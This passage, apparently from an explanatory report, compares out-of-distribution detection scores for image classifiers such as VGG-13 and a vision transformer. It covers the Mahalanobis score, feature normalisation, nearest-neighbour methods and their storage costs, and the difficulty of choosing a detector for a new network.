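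The transformer's pattern may be due to its less compact classes. In VGG-13, the class means and the head's weight vectors pointed in nearly the same directions, which suits scores that use class means or decision boundaries. They were much less closely aligned in the transformer, where the best-performing scores on mid and far inputs mostly measure deviations outside the main directions of the training data.

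The plain Mahalanobis score was rarely among the best detectors, except mainly on far OOD inputs for VGG-13 networks trained with Deep Gamblers, which lets the network abstain. Rescaling features to unit length improved the score in 93% of cases for VGG-13 and 61% for the transformer, but still seldom put it among the best. On ImageNet, however, the normalised score was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain version was best in 6%. Detector rankings on small images therefore don't reliably predict rankings on larger ones.

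Plain nearest-neighbour distance was not among the 22 scores, so the comparison does not show whether it beats the Mahalanobis distance. Earlier evidence slightly favours neighbour methods. In 2021, Szyc and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, with images from other ImageNet categories as the OOD set. They reported an AUROC of 0.942 for the local outlier factor, a neighbour method, and 0.937 for the full Mahalanobis method. Most of their ImageNet tests used only 50 of the 1,000 classes as familiar data. Neighbour methods can follow clusters of any shape, but they must store the training features. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 512 features each, they store 25.6 million numbers, compared with about 267,000 for the Mahalanobis score's class means and shared matrix.

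Choosing a detector for a new network remains difficult. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the neural-collapse predictor from *A Systematic Analysis* produced shortlists that were only about as good as random ones of the same length.
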